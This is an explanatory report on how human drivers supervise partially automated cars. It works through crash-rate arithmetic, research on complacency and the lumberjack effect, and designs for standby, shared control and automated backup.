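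Suppose engineers eliminate all 5,000 announced failures but none of the silent ones. They might well start with the announced failures, because the car records them. The failure rate halves, but crashes fall only from 1,050 to 1,000. If drivers become slightly less watchful without the warnings and miss 21% of silent failures instead of 20%, crashes return to 1,050. An algorithm that detects its own limits more reliably can therefore make the pair much safer than one that only fails less often.

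This advantage would survive a large drop in attention. With 90% of failures announced, drivers would have to miss 96% of the silent ones before crashes returned to their old level. A smaller rise in the miss rate for announced failures, from 1% to a little over 9%, would also cancel the gain. That could happen if the car announces more failures only because it asks for help more often, including when nothing is wrong. Drivers may then learn to treat requests as a nuisance. Designers should therefore count needless requests as well as the share of failures the car announces.

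A takeover request must also come early enough. In *Confidence Horizon for a Dynamic Balance Between Drivers and Vehicle Automation*, Herzberger, Usai and Flemisch (2022) propose that the car continuously estimate how far ahead it can still drive safely and from what point the driver could take over. If the two stretches overlap, there is time for a handover. If the car can manage another five seconds but the driver needs eight, neither can drive safely for three seconds, a gap they call a "deficit of control". The car should then perform a minimal risk manoeuvre, slowing down or stopping by itself. Without that manoeuvre, an announced failure could be as dangerous as a silent one. The proposal was a first sketch, and they had not yet compared it with a conventional design in a driving simulator.

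### The valley

In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman (2014) recalls arguing in 1990, before cars steered themselves, that automation was "most dangerous when it was mostly there". After seeing it work for hundreds or thousands of hours, people would expect it always to work and be surprised when it failed.

Norman expects partial automation to reduce the overall number of crashes, but thinks the remaining ones may be large, with many vehicles and a high injury rate. The crash-rate formula counts a scraped bumper and a motorway pile-up equally, so a designer should also multiply the crash rate by the average harm per crash. If crashes fall by a third but the average harm per crash doubles, total harm rises by a third.

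Frank Flemisch and colleagues described a valley of this kind in 2016. *Human Factors of Transitions in Automated Driving* (Lu, Happee and colleagues, 2016) summarises their idea: the hazard may be greatest at intermediate levels of automation, where a person has to monitor the system, rather than at the highest levels. This valley depends on how much of the driving the automation does, so a car can enter it by taking over steering as well as speed control, even if the reliability of both stays the same. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 18 experiments on people working with automation that supports part of this. In those experiments, the more the automation did, the worse its side effects were, such as poor human performance when it failed.

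Koopman and Osyk's valley depends on the failure rate, while the supervisor's role stays the same. Koopman and Osyk distinguish five regions:

1. The automation fails dangerously every few seconds. The supervisor should end the test, and such a car has no place on public roads.
2. The automation fails moderately often. The supervisor expects another failure within seconds or minutes and so tends to stay alert. The main risks are clumsy corrections and, eventually, fatigue.
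3. The automation fails infrequently. The supervisor may lose focus, although failures are still common enough to cause an unacceptable number of crashes. This is the "valley of degraded supervision".
4. The automation fails very infrequently and detects most of its failures. Even a fairly disengaged driver may cope, given enough warning. Makers of Level 3 cars aim for this region.
5. The automation practically never fails. The supervisor is there in case that belief is wrong, and it is hard to tell how effective such a supervisor would be.

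Koopman and Osyk draw two hypothetical curves across these regions, one for a car that is easier to supervise and one for a car that is harder. With the harder car, driver and automation together are less safe than an ordinary driver for part of the curve, which need not happen with the easier car. A company can therefore influence how far safety drops. Koopman and Osyk warn against the temptation to relax supervision as the software improves. They want companies to train and check their supervisors more rigorously when failures are between moderately frequent and infrequent.

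### Four routes to a higher crash rate

Crashes can increase as software improves because drivers may pay less attention, the remaining failures may be harder to correct, less capable drivers may start using the system, and drivers may lose skill.

Better automation can make the pair less safe most directly by causing the driver to lose attention. This raises the driver's miss rate for every kind of silent failure, including easy ones the driver would once have caught.

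Harder failures raise the miss rate even if attention stays the same. Norman points out that the last few per cent of driving situations contain the most difficult problems. Suppose a car has 100 failures per million miles. Ninety are easy to spot, and drivers miss 1% of them. The other ten are hard, and drivers miss 20%. That makes 2.9 crashes per million miles. If new software eliminates the ninety easy failures, the overall miss rate rises from 2.9% to 20%, but crashes fall to 2 per million miles.

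Harder remaining failures therefore can't increase crashes on their own, and a rising miss rate doesn't prove that drivers have become careless. But when the remaining failures are harder, a smaller drop in attention is enough to cancel the safety gain from better software. If drivers of the new software miss 30% of the hard failures instead of 20%, they crash 3 times per million miles, slightly more than before the improvement.

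Good automation also attracts people who find driving difficult. Carscoops, drawing on a *New York Times* report, mentions a 72-year-old Tesla owner who struggles to see at night, and a man with cerebral palsy who praised Full Self-Driving in a post that Tesla reposted. The system still requires a driver who can take over. If drivers who miss 5% of the automation's failures cover 90% of the miles, and drivers who miss 30% cover the rest, the average miss rate is 7.5%, or 1.5 times the rate for the more capable drivers alone.

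Whether this wider use does harm depends on what these people would otherwise have done. The Tesla owner says her car stopped her from hitting a pedestrian. If she would have driven at night anyway, the system may have made her safer even though she supervises it poorly. But if it leads people to make trips they would otherwise have avoided, it adds crashes.

Lost skill affects what drivers do after they notice a failure. Norman expects drivers to get out of practice just as Bainbridge's plant operators did. A trial lasting a few weeks is unlikely to reveal this loss of skill, because its participants already have years of practice. The effect would show up later, perhaps most clearly in people who have used automation since they learned to drive.

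### A formal case for weaker software

If better software makes people less careful, it might make sense to choose worse software. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020) examine this possibility with an economic model in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*. In the model, an employer relies on a worker and an AI system to find the right decision. One example is a self-driving lorry with a driver. The AI finds the right decision with probability *E* and the worker finds it with probability *e*, but a higher *e* takes more effort.

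The worker knows how good the AI is and chooses how hard to work. When the AI has the final say, the worker's effort matters only if the AI finds nothing, so a better AI makes effort less worthwhile and the worker is tempted to "fall asleep at the wheel". Giving the worker the final say can increase effort, because the worker can then choose an option the employer likes less.

In the simplest version, worker and employer want the same thing. The right decision is worth 1 to the worker, and effort *e* reduces the worker's payoff by *e*²/2. Effort brings an expected gain of (1 − *E*)*e*, so the worker does best by choosing *e* = 1 − *E*. The chance that neither the AI nor the worker finds the right decision is (1 − *E*)(1 − *e*), which equals *E*(1 − *E*). In the terms used for cars, the AI's failure rate is 1 − *E* and the worker's miss rate is *E*.

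With an AI that is right 10% of the time, the pair fails in 9% of cases. With one that is right half the time, it fails in 25%, the highest possible rate. The rate doesn't fall back to 9% until the AI is right 90% of the time. An employer whose best available AI is right half the time would therefore prefer a weaker one, or none. Athey and colleagues call a deliberately weakened system "unreliable AI". They also show that an employer should always want the better system if the worker's effort responds only weakly to the AI's quality, or if the worker's goals differ so much from the employer's that the effort is worth little to the employer.

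The driver of a private car does the work and also benefits from resting. In the simplest version of the model, the worker's net benefit after subtracting effort is 0.5 without AI and 0.625 with an AI that is right half the time. The worker is better off because the saving in effort outweighs the errors, even though the pair now fails in a quarter of cases. A driver could likewise be content with a car that has become more dangerous. Pedestrians and people in other cars bear part of the risk but don't benefit from the driver's rest.

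Choosing weaker software can be rational in the model, but the model is a poor guide to how good a car's software should be. In the simplest version, the worst point comes when the AI is right half the time, and every improvement beyond that reduces failures. Driving software on sale handles far more than half of the situations it meets. The model also treats effort as a choice made by someone who knows how reliable the AI is, but a driver's mind can wander without a decision. A carmaker that deliberately weakened its software would also put extra failures on the road, and drivers would miss some of them. If engineers can raise the share of failures that the software announces, that reduces crashes without adding failures.

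### Objections to the calculation

The argument that better software can increase crashes depends heavily on how often drivers miss the early software's failures. In the table, they miss only 1 in 10,000. If they missed 1 in 100, they would crash every 10,000 miles, and a hundredfold reduction in failures could not increase crashes even if drivers then missed every failure. So the argument requires people to be extremely good at supervising poor automation.

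There is some reason to think drivers are that good at catching failures, since nobody could keep selling a car that crashed every 10,000 miles. But crashes might also be rare because dangerous failures happen much less than once per 100 miles, in which case drivers need not be so good. Koopman and Osyk's curves are hypothetical, so they can't settle this. Experiments can measure the miss rate at particular failure rates, which would at least show whether it rises steeply enough as failures become rarer to make the pair less safe.

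The formula also covers only crashes that begin with a failure of the automation. A driver can cause a crash by intervening wrongly, for instance by accelerating when the car brakes for a cyclist the driver hasn't seen. A driver can also mistake the state of the system, which is called a mode error. Kyle Shanahan, head coach of the San Francisco 49ers, had used Full Self-Driving for years before he crashed into oncoming traffic in 2026. According to Carscoops, he bent down to pick up his phone, wrongly believing that the system was on. Because the automation wasn't driving, the product of failure rate and miss rate would not include this crash.

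On the other side of the account, automation prevents crashes that the driver would have caused by drifting out of lane or following too closely. To decide whether the pair is safer than the driver alone, a designer needs a fuller sum:

total crash rate = failure rate × miss rate + crashes from the driver's own errors while using the system + crashes that neither could prevent

Suppose that, per million miles, drivers cause 0.1 crashes through wrong interventions and mode errors, and other road users cause 0.5 that neither driver nor automation could avoid. The totals are then 1.6 crashes with the early software, 5.6 with the improved software and 0.7 with the mature software, compared with an average of about 1.9 for human drivers. The improved software is still the most dangerous, but its crash rate is 3.5 times that of the early software instead of five times. With the mature software,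 most crashes come from causes that the simple formula leaves out. Better software might also reduce wrong interventions, because a driver who trusts the car has less reason to grab the wheel, and this would partly offset the loss of attention.

The valley ends once the software is reliable enough. Even if drivers miss every failure, the crash rate from failures can't exceed the failure rate. So once the improved software fails less than once per million miles, it can't cause more of these crashes than the early software did. To match the human benchmark of one crash per 533,000 miles without any help from the driver, the improved software would have to become about 53 times more reliable, leaving aside crashes from other causes. If engineers halved its failure rate every year, that would take almost six years. It would take less time if drivers caught some of the failures.

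A company can avoid exposing its customers to the stage where better automation makes the driver and software together less safe. It can wait until the software is safe enough to drive unsupervised, then sell it as Level 4. Its test drivers still go through that stage, because they supervise the software on public roads as its failures become rarer.

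## How the driver's attention and readiness change as automation improves

Better software increases crashes only if drivers miss a much larger share of its failures once those failures are rare. Drivers may look at the road less, see a danger but expect the car to deal with it, or no longer have the skill to respond. Psychologists have studied each possibility, mostly in separate experiments and with different kinds of automation.

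Some loss of attention is reasonable, because a driver who has to correct the car twice a week has more reason to watch it than one who corrects it once a year. Finding that drivers look away more therefore doesn't show complacency unless they do so more than the car's reliability warrants. *Shared control versus traded control in driving* (de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink, 2022) reviews automation's pitfalls and connects complacency with trust that is too high for the automation's reliability. People can also trust automation too little and switch off a system that would have helped them.

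### Laboratory experiments on monitoring

The classic experiments come from aviation research. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. The participants did a tracking task by hand and managed the fuel while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, which the participants had to catch themselves. In some conditions the routine's detection rate stayed either high or low throughout. In others it switched between low and high every ten minutes.

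After about 20 minutes, people were substantially worse at catching the routine's failures if its reliability had stayed constant than if it had varied. When monitoring was their only task, they caught failures very efficiently in both cases. So they monitored poorly when they had other tasks to do and the routine's constant reliability gave them no reason to keep checking. A driver can create the same conditions by picking up a phone.

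These experiments mainly compared automation whose reliability was steady with automation whose reliability changed. Steady reliability can be low, so the result only indirectly supports the idea that people miss more failures of better automation. The participants also met several failures in a session, while a driver may go months without one. Molloy and Parasuraman came closer to the driver's situation in 1996 by including a single failure in a session. People who were busy with other tasks were more likely to miss it when it came late in the session than early.

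People who check automation less often seem to miss more of its errors. De Winter and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment in which people supervised a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with help from an automated adviser. Those who followed incorrect advice more often also checked the raw sensor readings less often.

### The lumberjack effect

Engineers can improve automation by making it do more or fail less. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues studied the effects of making it do more, in the meta-analysis of 18 experiments that Lu and colleagues cite. Each experiment compared at least two degrees of automation. At the higher degree, the machine performed a later stage of the task or needed less approval from the person.

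Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues recount in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* ("DOA" stands for degree of automation) that people with more automation performed better and had less work as long as it functioned. When it failed, they did worse than people with less automation and had poorer situation awareness. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

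The four researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment by degree of automation and by performance, then calculated how well the two rankings matched on a scale from −1 to 1. The average correlation was 0.51 for routine performance and −0.34 for performance after the automation broke down completely. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a breakdown, and five of those found a decline. Results for situation awareness were more mixed. Of eleven experiments, five found a loss, four no change and two an improvement.

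The penalty was largest in experiments where the more automated version chose the action as well as analysing the information. In those experiments (six at most), the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90. A car that steers and brakes by itself chooses actions, so it belongs to this category with the larger penalty, unlike a car that only warns of a hazard.

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students, and critics doubt that the pattern holds for professionals doing realistic work. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) tested the pattern with expert operators in a full-scale simulator of a nuclear power plant's control room. The experiment compared manual work with three degrees of automation as crews ran test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system. When a valve failed to close,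 crews with more automation coped no worse and scored better on measures of situation awareness. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment tested the wrong kind of failure. The valve broke, but the computer system that helped the crews kept working, and working automation may well help people deal with a broken valve. The equivalent test in a car would be to burst a tyre while the automation kept steering correctly. They add that the experiment had only eight crews in each condition, so it could have missed a real difference, and that it did not measure routine performance. The operators' ratings of how far out of the loop they felt did follow the lumberjack pattern.

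The objection about the valve is strong, and it means the experiment provides little evidence about automation that fails. But the objection does not fill the gap that Jamieson and Skraaning pointed out, and Wickens and his colleagues accept that the 2014 analysis lacked professionals in real settings. In an earlier article, Jamieson and Skraaning also argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so nobody can deduce from small experiments how people will perform in complex systems. This matters less for cars than for power stations, because most drivers have had no more training in supervising automation than the students had.

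### A better algorithm against a worse one

The lumberjack experiments varied how much the automation did, but the premise about better cars is about how rarely it fails. Dell'Acqua tested reliability more directly in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a study of recruitment. He hired 181 professional recruiters and asked each to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, based only on their mathematical ability. He built the applications from the records of an international test of adult skills, so he knew how good each applicant was.

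He randomly assigned the recruiters to work without AI or with one of three algorithms, which were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time. He told them how accurate their algorithm was. They practised with it on eight applications, with feedback, before the 32 that counted, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. They had to click on any part of an application to read it, so he could measure their effort in clicks as well as minutes.

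Recruiters with the 85% algorithm put in less effort and spent less time than those with the 75% algorithm, were more likely to accept its recommendation automatically, and judged the applicants less accurately. The more experienced recruiters accounted for most of these differences.

The difference in accuracy is small. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, worked out the following percentages of correct decisions from Dell'Acqua's regression results.

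| Help given | Algorithm alone | Recruiter with this help |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker algorithm | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better algorithm | 85% | 74.4% |

A recruiter who accepted every recommendation of the better algorithm would have been right 85% of the time. The actual recruiters did worse, losing more than ten percentage points by overruling the algorithm when it was right. Inattention can't explain that loss, because a recruiter who wasn't paying attention would have accepted the recommendations. In a car, the equivalent mistake is to grab the wheel when the automation is steering correctly.

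Collins also doubts that the recruiters were responding to accuracy. The instructions described the better algorithm as performing "very well" and the weaker one as performing "well", and the two sets of instructions differed in several other phrases besides the percentages. A second measure, which accounted for recruiters' confidence in each decision, separated the two groups more clearly, but the difference only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Collins is more optimistic that others could reproduce the findings on time and effort.

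Those findings are more useful for driving than the accuracy figures, because they concern how hard people work when they believe their automation is good. Dell'Acqua includes a mathematical model, like that of Athey and colleagues, in which better AI can lead to worse decisions because people make less effort. It assumes that a recruiter who checks an applicant always gets the right answer. In this model, people who underrate the algorithm make better decisions because their distrust makes them check. The real recruiters were right only 72% of the time without help, so their checking helped much less than the model assumes. A driver who looks up and sees a stationary lorry is nearly always right about it, so lost attention should do more harm in a car than it did in the recruitment experiment.

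### Measuring situation awareness

Experimenters can test what a driver is aware of by freezing a driving simulator without warning and asking questions, such as whether there is a vehicle in the fast lane or what the lorry ahead is about to do. They then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation. Endsley, who defined situation awareness, developed the best-known version of this method in 1988. Researchers can't freeze traffic on a real road, so there they question drivers during the drive or track their eye movements.

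Each method has a weakness. Drivers questioned during a drive can learn from the questions what to look for, and eye tracking records where drivers look but not what they have understood. Researchers can also test the wrong kind of knowledge. In the nuclear experiment, Jamieson and Skraaning asked operators how important various readings were given the plant's current state. Wickens and colleagues object that an operator may know that a valve matters without knowing whether it is open. Likewise, a driver can know that the mirrors matter before a lane change without knowing that a van is alongside.

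With these methods, researchers have found that automation can reduce or improve a driver's situation awareness. A 2014 review of the driving experiments, led by de Winter, found that awareness could improve when drivers had a reason to stay attentive, such as an instruction or a reward. This is probably because drivers who don't have to steer have more time to look around and more capacity to think about what they see. If they have a film to watch, they use that spare capacity to follow the film instead.

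The instructions drivers receive in an experiment therefore have a large effect on its result. Lu and colleagues make the same point about experiments in which drivers take back control, where results also depend heavily on the traffic and on exactly what the automation does. They prefer to classify driving by what people actually do, so two people in identical cars are in different states if one watches the road all the time and the other only occasionally. An experiment in which drivers are told to watch the road measures the best they can do, but a carmaker needs to know how they will behave on an ordinary drive after work.

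### Where drivers look and what else they do

The most complete evidence on how drivers behave with partial automation comes from *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025). It combines 41 studies, 19 on roads and 22 in simulators, that compared Level 2 driving with manual driving and had 1,482 participants in total.

Drivers looked away from the road more when the automation was on, by an average of about half a standard deviation, which statisticians regard as a medium effect. The difference did not vary significantly between roads and simulators. Drivers looked more at the instrument panel and also at other things away from the road, so they were not just checking the automation. Vasta and Biondi found no sign that researchers had left contrary results on gaze unpublished.

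An average like this doesn't show how dangerous the glances are. Ten one-second glances and one ten-second glance take the eyes off the road for the same total time, but during the long glance a car at 110 km/h travels about 300 metres before the driver looks back. NHTSA's distraction guidelines limit a single glance to two seconds and the total glance time for a task to twelve seconds.

The results on phones, conversation and other secondary tasks are weaker. In simulators, people did much more of them with the automation on, but that finding comes from only three groups of participants. Seven groups on real roads showed no significant increase. The simulator result may exaggerate the problem, since nobody can get hurt in a simulator, and Vasta and Biondi found signs of unpublished contrary results for this finding. The road result may understate the problem, because an experimenter was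 in the car in every study but one, and few people will start texting while someone is observing their driving.

Drivers may look away because they are bored and want stimulation. But when Vasta and Biondi combined the measurements of mental workload, they found no overall difference between Level 2 and manual driving. Supervising may take as much effort as driving, or the measurements may be too crude to show a difference. The most common behavioural test records how quickly drivers respond to a signal that repeats every few seconds, and slow responses can mean that a driver has either too much or too little to do.

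Experience with automation seems to affect how drivers respond to it. Vasta and Biondi review a study in which only drivers who were used to Level 2 systems reported a lower workload with the automation on. They suggest that these drivers then take up other activities to make up for the lower workload. They cite Dunn and colleagues, who argued in 2021 that drivers become more complacent and more likely to do distracting things as they get used to the automation. Bad experiences don't necessarily prevent this. De Winter and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which drivers of partly automated cars reported dangerous events, including braking for no reason and failures without warning, but still felt comfortable doing other things while the car drove.

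The best-known contrary evidence comes from a 2019 study of Tesla owners by Lex Fridman and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They analyzed recordings from cars with Autopilot, Tesla's earlier Level 2 system, which the owners used for about a third of their miles. The researchers examined almost 19,000 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off, many of them in tricky situations, and concluded that the drivers had remained vigilant enough to take over when needed.

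This evidence comes from ordinary trips in people's own cars, which most experiments don't cover. It counts against the idea that drivers stop supervising as soon as a car can steer, and fits better with the idea that they stop as failures become rare. Autopilot needed help often at that time, so its drivers were like Koopman and Osyk's supervisors who expect another failure soon and stay alert. The evidence doesn't show whether the same owners would stay as vigilant with software that needed help once a year.

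Neither body of evidence settles what will happen with door-to-door systems. Vasta and Biondi's search for studies ended in May 2024, so it could not include drivers' experience with the city-street systems that carmakers are introducing in 2026 and 2027. Drivers supervising these systems might stay more alert in city traffic than on a motorway, because something happens every few seconds. They might also come to trust the car sooner, and so relax, because they could see it handle fifty junctions without trouble in one afternoon.

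### Expecting the car to react

Drivers can watch the road and still fail to act. Trent Victor and colleagues showed this in 2018 in test-track experiments with 106 drivers. The drivers supervised a highly reliable automated car for about half an hour as it followed another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a rubbish bag, and the automation did not respond. Of the 76 drivers in the conditions that tested instructions and attention reminders, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking straight at it.

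The researchers had told drivers about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road. Victor and his colleagues attribute the crashes to mismatched expectations. The drivers saw the object but did not understand that they had to act themselves.

A short delay can cause such a crash. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h has a stationary lorry come into view 90 metres ahead. A driver who brakes firmly after one second stops about seven metres short of it. A driver who waits one more second to see whether the car will brake hits the lorry at about 61 km/h. Both drivers saw the lorry at the same moment, and eye-tracking data would show no difference in their attention.

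There is some evidence that reliability itself causes this kind of waiting. In a 2018 simulator experiment by Radlmayr and colleagues, summarised by de Winter and colleagues, drivers braked later in a critical situation if the automation had been 100% reliable than if it had been 50% reliable or if they had driven by hand. They may have assumed that the car would handle the situation. Of the studies described here, this one comes closest to testing the premise in a car, because it varied reliability and measured the response. But carmakers aren't choosing between 50% and 100% reliability, and the experiment doesn't show how much later drivers brake when the automation improves from one failure in 1,000 miles to one in 100,000.

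Kyle Shanahan, the football coach, suffered broken bones and a concussion in a crash after wrongly believing that Full Self-Driving was on. He described the attitude that years of uneventful use can produce. According to Carscoops, he told reporters that when he is going 20 miles an hour with the system engaged, "I honestly have zero worries".

People may also change their behaviour in ways that offset some of the safety a new system provides, which De Winter and colleagues call behavioural adaptation. Ships travelled faster after they got radar in the mid-twentieth century, and drivers in a 1998 simulator experiment chose higher speeds with adaptive cruise control than without it. At higher speeds, drivers have less time to correct a failure, so the miss rate can rise even if they are as attentive as before.

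### Loss of skill

Many writers on automation warn that people lose skills they no longer practise, but there is little experimental evidence that this happens to people who use automation. De Winter and colleagues explain that such evidence is hard to get because researchers would have to persuade one group to give up automation for a long time while another group kept using it.

Older experiments on memory give some idea of what to expect. In 1958 Ammons and colleagues taught 300 people to keep a model aeroplane level and pointing straight ahead while disturbances pushed it off course. Half practised for one hour and half for eight. They tried again after a break of between one day and two years. Those who had waited one or two years performed worse than at the end of their practice, but they recovered within about 15 minutes.

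That is reassuring for someone about to drive home by hand after months of automated commuting. It helps much less in an emergency, when the driver has a few seconds and no chance to warm up. People also forget step-by-step procedures more easily than continuous skills such as steering, so a driver may still steer well but be slow to recall what to do when, for example, the car begins to skid.

The closest comparison comes from pilots. In a 2016 simulator study, Haslbeck and Hoermann found that short-haul pilots flew better by hand than long-haul pilots, who probably make fewer landings a year. However, the two groups flew different types of aircraft, and some pilots may never have had much practice at manual flying. Concerned that manual skills might fade without practice, the FAA asked airlines in 2017 to encourage manual flying when conditions permit.

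The evidence on whether drivers lose skill is mainly anecdotal. Some Tesla owners told interviewers in 2022 that they felt uncomfortable or a little scared when they had to drive a car without automation. Their discomfort doesn't mean they drive poorly, and it might even make them more careful. Most of today's drivers have practised for far longer than Ammons's participants, so they may lose their skill more slowly.

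### Drivers who rely on the car to compensate

Some people, like the Tesla owner with poor night vision, use automation because they find driving difficult without it. Tesla encourages such use. According to Carscoops, the company has described Full Self-Driving as "a guardian angel for you, and others on the road".

In 1997, long before these products existed, Parasuraman and Riley suggested that low confidence and low skill were among the causes of overreliance on automation, because people who doubt their own ability hand over responsibility more readily. The drivers who trust the car most may therefore be the least able to correct its mistakes.

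Automation compensates well for a weakness in a task it takes over, so a person with weak arms benefits from a car that steers. It compensates less well for poor eyesight, because the main part of a Level 2 driver's job is seeing what the car has overlooked. The car and the driver may also have trouble with the same things. Suppose the car fails to detect 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at night, and the driver overlooks 1 in 20. If these errors were independent, both would miss 1 pedestrian in 20,000. But if the pedestrians the car misses are mostly people in dark clothes on unlit roads, the driver may overlook half of them. Both would then miss 1 in 2,000, ten times as many.

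Tired drivers are in a similar position. Automated lane keeping removes one of the most obvious dangers of driving while drowsy, but it also removes the drifting and sudden corrections that might have persuaded the driver to stop and rest. The driver's remaining job is to stay awake and watch, which is hard for a tired person with nothing else to do.

The reports from owners show that some people use Level 2 systems this way, but not how many do or whether doing so makes them crash more often. A trial with healthy, rested volunteers can't answer either question. It will tend to underestimate the miss rate among customers if bad drivers are especially keen to buy the system.

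### How well researchers have measured the premise

The best-supported part of the premise is that drivers look away from the road more when a car steers and controls its speed. Researchers have observed this in many groups of participants, on roads and in simulators. There is also good laboratory evidence that people with other tasks to do become worse at catching automation failures when the automation behaves consistently. The test-track crashes establish that some drivers will watch a failure happen without intervening, although the 28% figure applies to one kind of obstacle after one half-hour drive.

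How steeply the miss rate rises is much less certain, and the calculation of crash rates depends on it. Comparisons of Level 2 with manual driving can't show this, because they don't vary how often the automation fails. Experiments that do vary it use failure rates far higher than those of cars on sale.

In the earlier example, the improved software fails once every 10,000 miles, and drivers miss 1 failure in 20. To observe ten missed failures, researchers would need about 200 failures, or two million miles of supervised driving. At an average of 50 miles an hour, that is 40,000 hours of driving. For the early software, which fails every 100 miles but whose drivers miss only 1 failure in 10,000, ten misses would take ten million miles. No laboratory can run an experiment that large, but carmakers whose customers drive that far could compare how often drivers correct successive versions of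 the same software.

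## Choosing between supervision, standby, shared control and automated backup

Nobody has measured exactly how steeply the miss rate rises as automation improves, but designers still have to choose the driver's role. That role determines which failures the driver must notice and how long the driver has to correct them.

### Five divisions of the driving task

| Division | What the person must do | Which failures get through |
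|---|---|---|
| Constant supervision (Level 2) | Watch the road throughout and correct errors at once | Those the driver notices too late or expects the car to handle |
| Standby (Level 3) | Take over when the car issues a request | Silent failures, and requests that come too late or go unanswered |
| Shared control | Keep steering while the automation also applies force to the wheel | Errors that the driver follows or corrects too weakly |
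| Automated backup | Drive, as in a car without automation | Driver errors that the backup detects too late or not at all, and needless interventions |
| No driver, restricted domain (Level 4) | Nothing | Every failure that the car's own safe stop does not cover |

Supervision is relatively cheap and works on many roads because the maker relies on the driver to handle whatever the software can't. An attentive driver can also catch failures that come without a warning. But good software gives the driver little reason to stay attentive.

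On standby, drivers respond to a signal, which people find easier than supervising, and their time is freed for other things. But the car has to recognise its own limits early. According to de Winter and colleagues, the Level 3 system that Mercedes-Benz announced in 2021 worked only on certain stretches of motorway at up to 60 km/h, partly so that it could issue takeover requests ten seconds ahead. Guaranteeing that much warning is much harder at higher speeds or in a city.

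Automated backup reverses the usual roles, so that the person drives and the machine monitors, as Fitts and his colleagues suggested in 1951. The crash-rate formula changes accordingly:

crash rate = driver's error rate × backup's miss rate

A machine doesn't get bored, so its miss rate doesn't rise when it has little to do. But the driver's error rate might rise if having a backup makes people drive less carefully. In *To What Extent May Assistance Systems Correct and Prevent 'Erroneous' Behaviour*, Inagaki (2011) argues that this is less likely with automatic emergency braking than with adaptive cruise control, which keeps a set distance from the car ahead. Drivers see cruise control work every day, and relying on it lets them stretch their legs or look for a turning. Emergency braking acts rarely and for only a few seconds, so drivers have little chance to learn to trust it and gain nothing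 in those seconds by leaving the braking to it.

That argument is plausible, but Inagaki offers no measurements, and a driver might still be more willing to read a message in a car that can brake by itself. Inagaki reports that Japanese regulators worried about such reliance, so makers at the time designed emergency braking to soften collisions rather than prevent them. A backup also leaves the driver with all the routine work, so it doesn't make a long drive less tiring.

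At Level 4, no human corrects the automation's failures before they cause a crash. The maker therefore has to restrict the operational design domain until failures that would cause crashes are rare enough. This limits where the car can go, but its safety doesn't depend on a driver who may pay less attention as the software improves.

Many cars combine these divisions, for example by adding emergency braking to a system that the driver supervises. This helps less if both functions depend on the same camera, because both can miss a lorry that the camera fails to detect.

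### How haptic shared control works

In shared control, the driver and the automation perform the same task at the same time, and each could also do it alone in suitable conditions. A lane departure warning isn't shared control, because the driver still does all the steering. The driver and the automation can also share one task and trade another. For example, in a car with guiding forces on the steering wheel and adaptive cruise control, the driver shares the steering but hands over control of the speed.

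"Haptic" means that the driver feels the automation's contribution through touch. A simple system for steering works like this:

1. Cameras find the lane markings, and software calculates a target path.
2. The software compares this path with where the car is heading.
3. A motor applies torque, or twisting force, to turn the steering wheel towards the path. The further the car is off the path, the larger the torque.
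4. The driver's hands apply their own torque, and the wheel responds to the sum of the two and the resistance from the tyres.
5. The front wheels turn with the steering wheel, because the two remain mechanically linked.

Suppose the motor applies 2 newton metres to the left to bring the car back to the middle of the lane, while the driver applies 3 to the right to avoid a pothole. Ignoring the torque from the tyres, 1 newton metre to the right remains, so the car goes where the driver steers. Designers can limit the motor's torque so that the driver's is normally stronger.

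A weak motor is easy to override but steers poorly by itself. De Winter and colleagues describe a 2012 simulator experiment by Mulder and others in which fairly small guiding forces helped drivers stay closer to the middle of the lane in gentle bends. When drivers let go of the wheel, the car stayed on the road but kept to its lane less well. A stronger motor would have steered better but been harder for drivers to correct when it steered wrongly.

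If the software follows old lane markings into a row of traffic cones, the driver feels the wheel begin to pull the wrong way and can resist before the car has moved far. It is harder to feel that the system has stopped working, because a driver who is already following the target path feels almost no torque even when the system is working.

The same principle works for speed. Abbink's laboratory in Delft built an accelerator pedal that turns the signals of adaptive cruise control into forces against the driver's foot. Drivers using it kept larger safety margins to the car ahead and responded faster when the automation failed.

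Some systems combine the two inputs in software instead. Wang, Na and colleagues (2020), in *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control*, give the usual formula:

steering command = λ × driver's input + (1 − λ) × automation's input

The weight λ ranges from 0, where the automation has full control, to 1, where the driver does. If λ is 0.5 and the driver steers 10 degrees right while the automation steers 4 degrees left, the car steers 3 degrees right. The driver doesn't feel the automation's input through the wheel and notices it only when the car turns less than expected.

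Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021), in *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, tested shared control in a simulator. Their 32 participants had to take over just as, or one second before, the car ahead braked hard. In half of the trials, the automation kept half of the control and imitated a recording of an expert driver. On average, this increased the minimum time to collision with the car ahead. But drivers generally braked later with the automation's help, and several crashed in the more urgent trials. Sharing control therefore doesn't stop people from waiting for the car to act.

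Combining inputs also works badly when the driver and the automation are heading for different places. Flemisch, Kelsch and colleagues (2008), in *Automation spectrum, inner / outer compatibility*, give the example of a fork where the driver steers left and the automation steers right. Averaging the two inputs would send the car into whatever stands between the roads. They propose a rapid negotiation through forces on the wheel, with a separate piece of software that decides if time runs short. Their model is a horse and rider, in which the rider controls every movement with a tight rein and lets the horse find its own way with a loose one.

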